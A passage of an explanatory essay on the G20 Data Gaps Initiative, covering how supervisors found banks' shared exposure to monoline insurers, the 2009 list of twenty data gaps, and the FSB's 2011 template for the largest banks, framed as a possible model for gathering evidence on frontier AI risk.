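# The G20 Data Gaps Initiative as a model for finding missing evidence on frontier AI risk

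## What bank supervisors could not see before 2008

The G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI) is an international programme that lists gaps in economic and financial data and works to fill them. A data gap is information that policymakers need but do not have, or do not have in a timely and comparable form. The programme began in 2009, after the global financial crisis, and has had three phases: DGI-1 (2009–2015), DGI-2 (2015–2021) and DGI-3 (2022–2027).

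Four bodies recur in the programme's history. The G20 is a forum where the governments and central banks of major economies agree on common policies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in difficulty. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities' work on risks to the whole system. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) serves central banks as a bank and statistical centre.

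A supervisor is a public authority with legal power to inspect a bank and demand data from it. Bank regulators in the United States can set capital and reporting requirements, examine banks periodically and take enforcement action, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Much of what they look for is counterparty exposure, the amount a bank could lose if a particular party it deals with fails to pay. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in some institutions or markets spreads and disables the whole system. Shadow banking, which officials now call non-bank financial intermediation, is lending and funding outside regulated banks.

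The DGI's founding document, the IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), states that markets and policymakers were unprepared for events in areas that existing sources covered poorly, such as complex instruments and cross-border links between large institutions. It also states that a lack of statistics did not cause the crisis.

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may present a similar problem. Much of the evidence about its risks is developer-held, meaning that only the company that built a model can observe or release the relevant facts about the model and its use. A structured search for gaps, like the one the G20 began in 2009, might work for that evidence too, depending on which parts of the financial process worked.

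### A trade that looked free of risk

Michael Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, described a trade that became very popular among large dealer banks in the mid-2000s. Hsu then worked for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities firms, and later became acting head of a US bank supervisor.

In this trade, the bank bought AAA-rated structured paper (top-rated securities backed by pools of loans such as mortgages). It also bought a credit default swap on the same paper, a contract whose seller takes a regular fee and covers the buyer's losses if the paper defaults. In Hsu's example, the paper yielded 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the protection cost 15, so the bank kept 10. The "basis" is the price of protection minus the paper's yield spread, here 15 − 25 = −10, hence "negative basis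 trade". GlobalCapital's *Arb Vanishes In Negative Basis Trades*, a trade-press account, reports that the banks borrowed at around LIBOR, then the benchmark rate for loans between banks, so the 25 basis points are best read as income above the cost of funding.

The bank would collect $2.5 million a year on $1 billion of paper, pay out $1.5 million and keep $1 million. The return was so small that the trade was worth doing only in bulk.

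The main sellers of protection were the monoline insurers, companies that specialised in guaranteeing bonds. Hsu named Ambac, FGIC and MBIA, all rated AAA at the time.

Most reports to senior managers left out the trade because each of its risks seemed small or manageable. Measured market risk was zero because any fall in the value of the paper would bring an equal gain on the swap. The insurer would owe the bank a large sum only if AAA paper deteriorated badly, which most models treated as improbable. The bank would lose money only if both the paper and the insurer defaulted. If a model gave each event a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) and treated the two as independent, the chance of both would be one in a million, which a risk manager could reasonably ignore. Funding also seemed manageable because the market for short-term loans against highly rated securities had grown quickly.

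The weak step is assuming that an insurer's finances are independent of the mortgage securities it guarantees. An insurer that has guaranteed a great many of them gets into trouble when those securities do. Bankers call this "wrong-way risk", and at least one very large bank, UBS, left it out of its calculations. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of an investigation into UBS by its home supervisor, found that the bank relied mainly on its internal ratings of the monoline insurers and never assessed how concentrated its dealings with them were.

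The same investigation supports Hsu's account of the reports. UBS showed its senior managers only net mortgage positions, so any position it considered hedged dropped out of the total, even if the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. UBS held about $50 billion of the most senior slices of mortgage-related securities before the crisis, and did not grasp the extent of its exposure until August 2007. It wrote off about $21.7 billion on those slices, roughly half of its total write-downs of $42.8 billion up to mid-2008. Not all of the $21.7 billion came from negative basis trades, since some positions had only the 2 to 4 percent hedge and others had none. According to the commission, UBS's systems produced a large volume of information, but none of it gave early warning because UBS netted the positions before anyone senior saw the figures.

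### Banks in rows, insurers in columns

Better internal reporting at UBS would have helped the bank understand its own position, but it could not have shown anyone how many other banks were relying on the same insurers.

Examiners at the SEC and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York came across the trade at around the same time, and Hsu recalled that the New York Fed called to suggest comparing notes. Together they drew up a simple table. Each row was a bank or investment bank, each column was a monoline insurer, and each cell held the gross amount of protection the bank had bought from the insurer. Hsu called the row and column totals "eye-opening" but did not give them. The figures below are invented and show only how such a table works.

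| Protection bought, $ billion (invented figures) | Insurer X | Insurer Y | Insurer Z | Total for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Bank B | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Bank C | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Bank D | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| **Total for the insurer** | **45** | **15** | **10** | **70** |

Suppose Insurer X has $5 billion to pay claims, and the paper it has guaranteed loses a fifth of its value. Bank A would claim $2.4 billion, and Bank C, the largest customer, would claim $2.8 billion. Insurer X could pay any one of the four banks in full, so a careful risk manager at any of them could conclude that the protection was sound. But the four claims total $9 billion. The shortfall is visible only in the column total, which no bank can calculate because each knows only its own row. A supervisor with access to only one bank couldn't calculate it either.

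Hsu believed this was the first time anyone had compiled derivatives exposures in this way. This is a participant's recollection from an anniversary event, and Hsu did not claim that the table led any bank to cut its positions. The concentration is well documented. The Joint Forum, an international committee of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, reported in *Credit Risk Transfer* (2008) that the monolines were one of the three main groups that had borne the risk of the senior slices, and that some firms had large, concentrated exposures to the monolines.

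Official statistics were no substitute. The BIS had long compiled figures on international bank lending, but these combined the claims of all banks headquartered in one country on borrowers in another, as Tissot and Bese Goksu explain in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*. Nobody could use them to identify an individual bank's claims, let alone its dealings with a particular insurer.

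### The Top 20 reports

Supervisors faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in 2008, when they scrambled to work out which banks stood to lose money if Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, or AIG, a US insurer, failed to pay. Lehman collapsed that September, and the US government rescued AIG the same month. The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of supervisors from ten countries, extended the monoline template to large banks outside the United States.

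The Senior Supervisors Group's *Progress Report on Counterparty Data* (2014) describes how this "Top 20" project worked. Each bank listed its twenty largest exposures to each of three kinds of counterparty, for up to sixty names in total: banks and broker-dealers, other financial institutions, and non-financial companies. The form covered derivatives, securities lending, short-term secured borrowing and lending, ordinary loans, short-term deposits with other banks, and holdings of the counterparty's own shares and bonds. For derivatives, banks entered the amount owed, the collateral held and the net figure separately, so supervisors could now see a position even if it was hedged or secured.

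Ten banks began official reporting in October 2008 and three more in November, too late to help with the collapse of Lehman Brothers. By January 2011, nineteen banks were reporting. At first they submitted daily reports, due within two business days. In April 2011 they switched to weekly reports, due within three business days.

The project also aimed to test whether banks could produce such figures at all. Hsu says each supervisor knew its own banks' exposures and lacked only the combined picture. But the Senior Supervisors Group reported that many firms discovered during the crisis that they could not add up their own exposures to a counterparty quickly or with confidence. If so, pooling the data would not have been enough, because some of the banks' figures were unreliable. The problem remained after four years of practice. In 2012, thirteen of the nineteen banks met the weekly deadline,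 but only nine could update all the critical figures as often as the supervisors required, and fourteen admitted difficulty checking their data before sending them. Two US banks submitted worse data than in earlier years, mainly because the staff who produced the report had left. Banks whose supervisors treated the exercise as a priority did better than the rest.

The reports were flawed but proved useful. When fears of a Greek default spread to other euro-area governments and their banks in 2011, the reports were, according to Hsu, the only way authorities could see exposures across the whole system. In March 2013 the project moved to a permanent data hub at the BIS.

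### Warnings from 1998 and 1999

Officials had come close to this idea a decade earlier. Between January and September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a large, lightly regulated US hedge fund, lost almost 90 percent of its capital. The Federal Reserve brokered a rescue by the fund's creditors because it feared that a rushed sale of the fund's positions might stop some markets from functioning.

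GAO's inquiry into what regulators had known about the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management describes a problem much like the later monoline episode. The fund held derivatives with a face value of about $1.4 trillion and dealt with more than 75 counterparties. Examiners concentrated on each regulated firm's largest exposures, and the fund was not among them at any firm. Most of its creditors held collateral, so their exposure after deducting it appeared small. If the fund had failed, individual firms might have lost $300 million to $500 million each. Every major creditor could have survived such a loss, but the danger was that they would all sell at once.

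Some lists of exposures already existed. A group of securities firms voluntarily told regulators about the twenty largest counterparty exposures of their derivatives affiliates, but net of collateral and without routinely naming the counterparties. Nobody can add up anonymous entries across firms. GAO thought that regulators would have been more likely to recognise the problem had they looked at gross exposures and combined them across industries, and it suggested that they might share named lists with one another. That is, in outline, the table that Hsu and the New York Fed drew up some years later. (A fund like LTCM, of moderate importance to everyone, could still fall below a top-twenty cut-off, though a separate list for non-bank financial firms makes this less likely.)

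The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the heads of the Treasury and the main US financial regulators, treated excessive borrowing as the main problem and relied mostly on market discipline, meaning lenders' caution, to restrain it. The report also called for more disclosure. American Banker's *Clinton Panel* reported a proposal for quarterly figures from all but the smallest hedge funds, which would need legislation. Twelve large banks and securities firms offered to give regulators lists, with names, of their biggest exposures on request, if the arrangement stayed voluntary, informal and confidential. GAO objected that firms could then withhold information and that regulators could not verify what they received. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator told GAO that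 they already shared important information case by case, and that this generally worked well.

Regulators tightened their guidance to bank examiners, and the industry group published further recommendations in 2005. But if Hsu is right that the monoline table was the first of its kind, nobody had put GAO's suggestion into practice before it.

A second proposal came out of the Asian financial crisis. Finance ministers and central bank governors from 22 countries (the G-22) met in Washington in April 1998 and set up three working groups. The Working Group on Transparency and Accountability (1998) recommended that a group of officials and private firms examine how to compile and publish data on the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds and other institutional investors. As with the BIS lending statistics, which grew out of the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s,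 national authorities would collect the figures and an international body would publish them. These data would have been aggregates, so they would probably not have exposed the monoline problem, though they might have shown how fast lending outside the banks was growing. The working group also recognized that lenders may not act on published statistics. Before the Asian crisis, the BIS figures had shown a rapid rise in short-term borrowing by some Asian countries, and banks had gone on lending.

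In October 2009 the IMF and FSB recorded that the proposal "was not taken forward". One of their twenty recommendations was to revisit it, this time as a standard template for the international exposures of large non-bank financial institutions.

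## How the list of twenty data gaps was drawn up in 2009

The IMF and FSB had about seven months to write the list that revived the G-22 proposal. In spring 2009 a G20 working group asked them to explore gaps in information and propose better data collection before finance ministers and central bank governors next met, in November. (The IMF's conference papers date the request to March. The October report dates it to April, when the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed it.)

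The organisers of the wider consultation already had a rough idea of what it would find. In December 2008 the IMF had set up the Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics, which it chairs. The other members are the BIS, the European Central Bank (ECB), the EU's statistical office Eurostat, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the United Nations and the World Bank. According to the IMF's *Statistical Developments Arising from the Global Crisis* (2009), the group asked data users in its own agencies which data gaps the crisis had exposed. Within a few months it had provisionally identified four areas: the financial sector, the balance sheets of other sectors, housing, and instruments that transfer credit risk. It had also concluded that poor statistics did not cause the crisis, which the October report repeated. *Addressing Information Gaps* (March 2009), an IMF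 staff note, had called for more detailed disclosure by systemically important institutions and more transparency in derivatives markets.

### Asking the users

That consultation was held in Washington on 8 and 9 July 2009 to learn which gaps had mattered most in the build-up to the crisis. The participants' list in the IMF's *Users Conference on the Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009) names 41 officials from 24 countries and territories. Nearly all came from central banks and finance ministries, and a few from regulators. Seven international bodies also sent staff. The list includes no private banks, academics or national statistical offices.

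Starting with official users made sense because people who had tried to follow the crisis as it happened could say what data they had needed and lacked. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had helped to draw up the monoline table, sent two people, and one of them spoke in the session on derivatives and funding markets. But most participants would not have to supply the new data, and the banks that would were absent. The IMF's *Summary of Key Points Made at the Users Conference* (2009) records that participants knew new collections would be expensive and wanted the gaps ranked by cost and benefit. The October report gave no cost estimates, but it included a promise to consult on costs afterwards, including with the private sector "where appropriate".

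After the conference, IMF and FSB staff drafted the report and consulted the Inter-Agency Group and the experts who had attended. The staff acknowledged "differences in emphasis" but found broad consensus on where the gaps lay. They did not record who had differed or over what, so only the wording of the recommendations shows how they handled disagreement. In July, for example, one idea was for an international agency to compile data on perhaps the fifty largest institutions. Some national supervisors faced legal limits on sharing such data, and one way round this was to rely on published accounts. The IMF and FSB settled on asking the FSB to "investigate the possibility" of better sharing and to draft a reporting template, to be used only after wide consultation.

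Seven of the twenty recommendations (3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 14) are for investigation, further work or a feasibility study. A government can accept a study without committing to hand over any data, which probably made agreement easier. Ministers and governors endorsed all twenty at St Andrews in Scotland in November and asked for an action plan by June 2010.

Participants raised more specific objections at a second conference, in Basel in April 2010, where statisticians and financial stability experts discussed how to carry out the list's recommendations. The IMF's *Summary of the Proceedings of the High-Level Conference* (2010) reports that some participants doubted they could supply certain bank indicators every quarter. Others did not consider better government finance data a high priority, because they thought the existing figures, though imperfect, were probably good enough to reveal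 problems. No recommendation was dropped as a result. The action plan of May 2010 gave each one a lead agency and a timetable, and let countries with weaker statistical systems move more slowly. Participants in Basel also agreed to put off revising the list of bank indicators until regulators had settled new capital and liquidity rules.

IMF staff then held talks with individual G20 members between November 2010 and March 2011. They presented the results at a third conference, in Washington on 30 and 31 March 2011, which all G20 members and five other financial centres attended.

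### The twenty recommendations

The table groups the recommendations as the October report does. The names of the lead bodies come from the IMF and FSB action plan of May 2010 and from an overview note the IMF and FSB prepared for the Basel conference. The last column follows a chart in the action plan. "Existing" means agreed definitions and data collection were already in place but needed improvement, and "new" means someone first had to work out what to measure and how. IOSCO is the international organisation of securities regulators.

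| No. | Gap | Body in charge | New or existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (action plan and yearly progress reports) | IMF, FSB | – |
| | **Risk in the financial sector** | | |
| 2 | Indicators of banks' financial health | IMF | Existing |
| 3 | Extreme risks and concentrations hidden by averages | IMF | New |
| 4 | System-wide leverage and maturity mismatch | BIS, IMF | New |
| 5 | Credit default swaps | BIS | Existing |
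| 6 | Disclosure about complex structured products | IOSCO | New |
| 7 | Securities issued and held | BIS, ECB, IMF | Existing |
| | **International network connections** | | |
| 8 | Links between individual financial institutions | FSB | New |
| 9 | Largest institutions' exposures to sectors and national markets | FSB | New |
| 10 | Countries missing from surveys of cross-border lending and investment | BIS, IMF | Existing |
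| 11 | Detail and timeliness of the same surveys | BIS, IMF | Existing |
| 12 | Countries' foreign assets and liabilities | IMF | Existing |
| 13 | Companies' cross-border exposures | BIS | New |
| 14 | International exposures of large non-bank financial institutions | BIS | New |
| | **Sectoral and other data** | | |
| 15 | Balance sheets and financial flows by sector | IMF | Existing |
| 16 | Distribution of income, spending and wealth within sectors | OECD | New |
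| 17 | Comparable government finance figures | IMF | Existing |
| 18 | Public sector debt | World Bank | Existing |
| 19 | Real estate prices | BIS, Eurostat | Existing |
| | **Communication** | | |
| 20 | Website of main indicators for G20 economies | Inter-Agency Group | Existing |

Eleven recommendations improved on something that already existed, and eight needed a new framework. The list also uses the word "gap" broadly, since Recommendation 20 deals partly with figures that were already available. Adelheid Burgi-Schmelz, who directed the IMF's statistics department, told the July conference that official suppliers had published important data that users did not know about (Ramirez-Djumena, 2009, *IMF Works to Plug Data Gaps Exposed by Crisis*).

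### Why the data were missing

The problem with data on credit default swaps, the contracts at the centre of the monoline episode, was access. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, a private US company, kept a central record of trades. The BIS had published statistics since 2005, but only twice a year, for a small group of rich countries, and with little detail about the parties. Borio (2010) recalled in *The financial crisis*, a speech to central bank statisticians, that the company's figures on the volume of swaps written on each borrower became available only well into the crisis. By then supervisors could also obtain the names of the parties, but the public could not.

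A committee of central bankers at the BIS began to review these statistics in September 2008 and approved changes in June 2009, a month before the users' conference. Recommendation 5 therefore endorsed changes that central banks had already approved. From June 2010, the BIS would collect separate figures for hedge funds, for the shell companies used in securitisation and for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. From June 2011, it would add the region of the counterparty and more detail on the assets that the swaps covered. According to the IMF's *Summary of the Proceedings of the G-20 Senior Officials Conference* (2011), the BIS and its committee had finished their part by March 2011, and the first full figures were due late that year.

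This was done quickly, but the new figures would not have reproduced the monoline table. They group counterparties by type and region, so they could show how much business dealers did with hedge funds but not that several banks relied on the same insurer. The IMF and FSB left exposures to named counterparties to the bank template under recommendations 8 and 9.

Nobody had agreed what to measure for leverage and maturity mismatch. Leverage is the ratio of an institution's assets to its own capital. A maturity mismatch arises when an institution pays for long-term assets with short-term borrowing, which its lenders may refuse to renew. Both are fairly easy to calculate for one bank but much harder for a whole financial system.

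Borio mentioned "double leverage" as a reason why totals for a sector can overstate its ability to absorb losses. Suppose that Bank A and Bank B each have $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital (invented figures). Together they appear to have $200 billion of assets and $20 billion of capital, so their leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 10. But if Bank A owns all of Bank B's shares, worth $10 billion, the simple sum counts that $10 billion twice, as an asset of A and as the capital of B. The pair then has $190 billion of outside assets and only $10 billion of capital to absorb losses on them, so its leverage is 19. To correct the totals, a statistician needs to know who owns what within the sector.

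The BIS had made some progress on maturity mismatch by using its international banking statistics to estimate the funding gaps on banks' international balance sheets. It found that these gaps seem to grow slowly over a long period, so authorities could track them. But the statistics covered only banks' international business. The action plan warned that extending such totals was unlikely to capture system-wide leverage reliably, and that the alternatives would need data on individual institutions. It added that a single measure across sectors might mislead, because leverage means something slightly different in each.

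The IMF and BIS therefore planned to seek agreement on concepts, then choose measures, then work out which data the measures required and whether collecting them was worth the cost. An IMF conference in May 2010 included academics and private firms. The two institutions aimed to finish by June 2011, but in March 2011 they were still working on the concepts, and officials counted leverage and maturity mismatch among the hardest items on the list. In July 2009 José Viñals, then head of the IMF's capital markets department, had pointed to a more basic difficulty, that nobody had a definition of financial stability as good as central banks' well-established definition of price stability.

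Real estate prices were a more ordinary statistical problem, since many countries had figures but they were hard to compare across countries. For example, when more large houses are sold in a year, an index based on average sale prices will rise even if no individual house has become more expensive, while an index that follows the same houses over time will not. Borio complained that the available series also covered too little of the market and did not go back far enough. In April 2010 the BIS held residential price indices for thirteen G20 economies and a commercial property index for only one, although commercial property secures a significant share of many banks' lending.

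The remedy was a handbook of common methods for measuring residential property prices. Eurostat was already leading work on it before the G20 took an interest. A third draft appeared in January 2011, and the handbook was expected to be finished by the end of that year. The BIS also had to ask central banks for permission to publish indices it already held. Commercial property remained further behind, and the 2011 conference included a call to work with private data vendors.

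Recommendation 13 also dealt with companies' offshore debts and derivatives, which national statistics could miss. National accounts record a transaction where the entity making it is resident, so if a company borrows through an offshore subsidiary, the debt does not appear as borrowing by a company in its home country. In some emerging markets, small and medium-sized exporters had taken on exchange-rate risk through derivatives booked abroad, without the authorities knowing. Authorities learned of some companies' offshore loans only when the crisis intensified and the debt returned to the companies' own balance sheets. Officials would need accounts for the whole corporate group to see such positions, and the methods for combining those accounts with national statistics did not yet exist.

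### Setting priorities

The October report treated the two sorts of work differently. Improvements to existing collections could carry on, with more urgency. New initiatives needed a ranking, and the IMF and FSB gave three of them the highest priority:

- measures of aggregate leverage and maturity mismatch in the financial system;
- information on the financial links of systemically important global institutions;
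- identification of the cross-border activities of non-bank financial institutions.

They based this choice on "the discussions held" and published no scores or cost-benefit calculation, so the ranking is best read as a summary of expert opinion.

The action plan's chart, with the four themes as rows and the state of the framework as columns, helped a little by separating tasks that needed effort from tasks that needed new ideas. But all three top priorities were in the column for new frameworks, so the easiest progress would come on items that the experts had ranked lower. Officials in Basel and the action plan both acknowledged that some of the hardest recommendations were among the most important. The FSB's working group on the largest institutions adopted a stricter test than the one used for the whole list. It asked its members to justify each data request with a concrete example from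 the crisis or a plausible hypothetical one.

Officials' priorities could change quickly. Some officials in Basel played down government finance data only weeks before the rescue of Greece, which had badly understated its budget deficit. By March 2011, senior officials considered good and timely government finance figures essential. They also gave high priority to data on property prices and links between financial institutions, and suggested that statistical agencies might have to move staff and money away from traditional statistics. *Progress Through Crises*, a paper from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, later included poor assessment of the public finances in important countries among the failings that the global crisis exposed.

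### Missing data or failure to act

The IMF and FSB said that a lack of statistics did not cause the crisis, but that gaps in the data left authorities unprepared. Both claims can be true if the gaps affected the course of the crisis more than its origin. Once losses began, nobody could quickly tell who would bear them, as supervisors found with Lehman Brothers and AIG. On this reading of the report, filling the gaps would help authorities respond to a crisis faster and with better-aimed measures, but would do less to prevent one.

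Other IMF statements went further. John Lipsky, then its second-in-command, told the July 2009 conference that information gaps were an important reason for the failure to see risks building up. The IMF's *Finding New Data* (2010) argued that a lack of data had kept regulators from fully measuring maturity mismatch and the connections between institutions. Bese Goksu and Heath (2016), in *To Plug the Gaps*, wrote that the gaps had "hindered detection" of growing risks.

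Borio, a BIS economist, disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the speech, he accepted that some data were missing, particularly on how many dollars European banks needed to borrow. Nobody had noticed this need, and the BIS could estimate its size only after the crisis had begun. But Borio argued that crises occur mainly because people misread the statistics they have and fail to act on them. As evidence, he cited a simple warning signal, which is triggered when asset prices, especially property prices, and the ratio of credit to GDP are both well above their long-run trends. He said this signal had detected the danger using only data available at the time, while the stress tests run before the crisis had all missed it. Officials looking at the same credit boom had disagreed about whether it was sustainable, and data alone could not settle the argument. Borio restated the case in *The Great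 Financial Crisis* (2013).

In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reached a similar conclusion about the IMF's own failure to warn clearly of the crisis. Staff had ignored or misinterpreted figures they already had on credit growth, leverage, risky instruments and household balance sheets. In April 2008 the IMF published an estimate of the financial sector's losses without any additional access to data, which suggests that a lack of data was not what had held it back earlier. The IMF had also warned about some emerging markets, and praised the financial systems of some advanced economies, despite having limited data. The evaluators gave more weight to groupthink, poor communication between departments and fear of contradicting powerful governments than to missing data. Several senior staff members felt that strong dissent could ruin a career.

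This is strong evidence about economists who watch whole economies, but weaker about bank supervisors. The evaluators doubted that IMF teams would have known what to do with more data on individual banks. The SEC and New York Fed staff who drew up the monoline table did know what to do with such data, and the totals surprised them. UBS, though, had plenty of information about its own positions, and netting hid the important part from its managers.

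Missing data and inaction sometimes overlap as explanations. Some of the data were probably missing in 2007 because regulators had not acted on GAO's 1999 suggestion that they pool data on named exposures.

The two diagnoses lead to different priorities. Borio wanted comparable property prices and, above all, timely balance sheets covering each bank's worldwide operations. Data on exposures between named institutions, which the IMF and FSB had placed in their top three, were in Borio's view "nice to have". Borio thought crises behave more like a tsunami than a row of dominoes, because institutions hold similar assets, rely on similar funding and come under pressure together. The monoline table complicates this argument, because adding up named exposures was how supervisors discovered a position the banks shared. But Borio was right that supervisors also need balance sheets to interpret such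 a table. A $2.8 billion claim on a failing insurer threatens a bank with $5 billion of capital far more than one with $50 billion. Borio also agreed that detailed exposure data help supervisors manage a crisis once it has started.

Nigel Jenkinson, an adviser at the FSB, took a middle position at the 2011 conference, arguing that lack of data had not been the key problem but that the absence of high-quality information had weakened risk assessment and policy. That seems a fair guide to what the list could achieve if officials acted on the figures. Much of the evidence needed to judge whether a boom was dangerous already existed, and the most likely gain was from better property data. The gain could be large in finding out who would lose money if a particular firm failed, because that evidence did not exist in usable form.

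The method was also limited because asking users what they had lacked in the last crisis tends to produce a list suited to that crisis. *Progress Through Crises* describes the same pattern in earlier decades, with new figures on external debt after the Latin American crisis of the 1980s and on foreign exchange reserves after the Mexican crisis of 1994. Borio saw little alternative, because agreement to pay for better data is almost impossible to reach in calm times. The IMF and FSB acknowledged that data collection would have to adapt as markets changed, and participants in Basel warned that it might lag. Yet recommendation 1 required only yearly reports on progress with the existing items, and none of the twenty called for repeating the search for gaps.

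## Negotiating the reporting template for the largest banks, 2011 to 2021

The FSB searched for gaps a second time on one part of the list. Recommendations 8 and 9, on the links and exposures of the largest institutions, had called for a draft reporting template by the end of 2010. The FSB published the draft about nine months late, in *Understanding Financial Linkages*, a consultation paper dated 6 October 2011. Banks and others had until 8 November to comment.

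The FSB designed the template for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, had tested 73 of the world's largest banks and initially expected to include 28 in this group. The FSB might also ask a few other large banks to report.

### How the FSB chose what to ask for

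A working group of experts in statistics and financial stability, led by Aerdt Houben of the Dutch central bank, started from four questions:

1. What information about these banks' links and shared exposures was missing before and during the crisis?
2. Since the next crisis will probably have a different cause, where else is there a compelling case for more data?
3. How might better data improve policy?
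4. How can authorities limit the extra cost by building on data that banks already report?

The answers to the first question fell into five areas of risk. On concentration, authorities had not seen how many complex securities the large institutions held, or how heavily they all relied on short-term borrowing to fund them. On market risk, authorities could not tell how much a fall in the price of those securities would hurt each bank. On funding, they did not know which banks depended on lenders likely to withdraw at the same time, such as money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and let their own investors withdraw quickly. On contagion, they could not trace how one firm's failure would affect others. On sovereign risk, the risk that a government fails to repay, figures on banks' holdings of government debt were so sparse and inconsistent that European authorities had to run special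 data collections in 2010 and 2011.

The FSB's answer to the second question was less complete. All five areas come from events between 2007 and 2011, and the paper does not separately list gaps that a different kind of crisis might expose. The FSB's main precautions were to ask for a lot of detail and to arrange for further requests at short notice. It also admitted that nobody could know whether the missing data would have changed what authorities did.

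For the third question, the working group gave ten examples of what authorities might find out. Five of them, in simpler words, were:

- Are the large banks together building up loans on commercial property in a particular country, and which of them have the most?
- Do several banks have growing exposures to the same firm, as they did to AIG and Lehman Brothers?
- How much have the banks lent in dollars to companies in a given country, and when do those loans fall due?
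- Which banks would suffer most from a run on money market funds?
- Which banks fund themselves in the same way as one that is failing, and so might lose their lenders' confidence too?

The question about AIG and Lehman Brothers is the same one the monoline table had covered for three insurers. The questions about property and similar funding concern the shared weaknesses that Borio had stressed. The two kinds of question require different data, which is the main reason the template grew so large.

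To limit costs, the working group took its categories where it could from national accounts and the BIS's international banking statistics. It hoped banks could add up their template figures to fill in the BIS returns they already sent.

### What the 2011 draft asked for

The draft covered four kinds of data. Institution-to-institution data show a bank's exposures to, or funding from, named counterparties. Institution-to-aggregate data show the same for whole countries, sectors and markets. The other two kinds were structural data about each bank and data that a bank would supply only on request. The table sets out the proposals for the first two kinds.

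| Data | Coverage | Breakdown | Frequency | Delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures to named counterparties | 50 largest | 8 instruments | Weekly or monthly | 3 days |
| Funding from named providers | 50 largest | 5 instruments, each by 3 to 5 maturities | Weekly or monthly | 3 days |
| Exposures to countries, sectors and markets | 30 countries in full detail; 38 more and 6 regions in less | Country, sector, instrument, currency, maturity | Quarterly | 4 weeks |
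| Funding by type | All funding | Instrument, currency, maturity; sector and country where the bank knows them | Quarterly | 4 weeks |

The eight instruments in the first row were loans and credit lines, securities lending, repos (short-term loans backed by securities), money market placements, tradable debt and shares, credit hedges, derivatives, and unsecured exposures from settling payments. Fifty counterparties and eight instruments make 400 cells. A bank would report up to five measures for each cell: the principal, the gross exposure at current market prices, the collateral, the net exposure, and an estimate of how large the exposure might become.

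The FSB defined net exposure as gross exposure, minus credit hedges and collateral held, plus any excess collateral the bank has handed over. In an invented example, a counterparty owes a bank $10 billion. The bank holds $6 billion of collateral, has bought $3 billion of credit protection and has handed over no collateral, so its net exposure is $1 billion. A supervisor who also has the gross exposure and collateral figures can see that the exposure would rise to $4 billion if the seller of the protection failed.

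A single list of 50 could omit an insurer if other banks and large companies ranked above it. This was less likely in the Top 20 reports, which had separate lists. The FSB asked what it would cost banks to add ten names chosen by the authorities, which would be one way to include such an insurer.

For exposures to whole markets, the 30 countries to be reported in full detail were 25 whose financial sectors the IMF considered systemically important, four other FSB members, and the Cayman Islands. The FSB wanted each exposure reported both by immediate borrower and by final risk. If a bank lends to a firm in Italy and a German company guarantees the loan, the immediate borrower is in Italy but the final risk is in Germany. Many banks hedge a whole portfolio at once, so to report final risk they would have to decide how to divide the hedge among countries and sectors.

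The structural data would show which payment and custody services a bank dominated, how its group of companies was organised, and how much income, capital and bad debt it had.

The FSB divided data on request into two types. Banks and authorities would define "passive" data reports in advance, and banks would produce them at a few days' notice, provisionally five. In a crisis, for example, authorities might ask for quarterly figures every month. "Ad hoc" data would cover questions nobody had foreseen. The FSB proposed a six-step procedure for ad hoc requests, starting with a check that the data did not already exist and ending with a review of what had gone wrong. It also wanted to check the system at least once a year.

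### The arithmetic of detail

The cost of the institution-to-aggregate data depended mostly on how many of the five dimensions banks would have to "cross", meaning report in every combination. In a fully crossed table, one cell might hold a bank's property loans to companies in Spain, in Swiss francs, due in one to three months. With the most detailed categories the FSB was considering, the number of cells is:

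30 countries × 12 sectors × 10 instruments × 7 currencies × 5 maturities = 126,000

That count covers one measure, and the FSB listed four, which brings the total to 504,000 cells. The less detailed option, with 7 sectors, 8 instruments and 3 maturities, still has 35,280 cells per measure, and the remaining countries and regions could add up to 18,480 more. Most cells would be empty at most banks, but a bank's systems would need to be able to fill any of them.

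The alternative was a pair of tables with three dimensions each. One would cross country, sector and instrument, and the other would cross instrument, currency and maturity:

(30 × 12 × 10) + (10 × 7 × 5) = 3,600 + 350 = 3,950

This is about 3 percent of the full version, but the smaller form cannot connect a country or sector with a currency or maturity. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to companies in Turkey and $10 billion to companies in Germany. The first table shows those two amounts. The second shows $10 billion of loans in dollars due within a month, and the equivalent of $10 billion in euros due in more than a year. The Turkish companies might owe all the dollars, in which case they will need $10 billion in foreign currency within a month if the bank does not renew the loans, or they might owe none. Both cases produce the same two tables, so a supervisor could say only that the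 Turkish companies owe between zero and $10 billion in dollars.

Answering the example question about dollar loans to companies in a given country therefore requires data broken down by at least four dimensions at once. The first small table alone can answer the question about commercial property, and the second can show whether a bank as a whole has borrowed short-term in one currency to lend long-term in another.

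The FSB argued that crossing all five would give analysts the most flexibility and reduce the number of later requests. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a different kind of crisis. But it is hard to reconcile with the working group's own rule that every request needed an example, because most of the 126,000 combinations had no specific intended use.

### What the banks objected to

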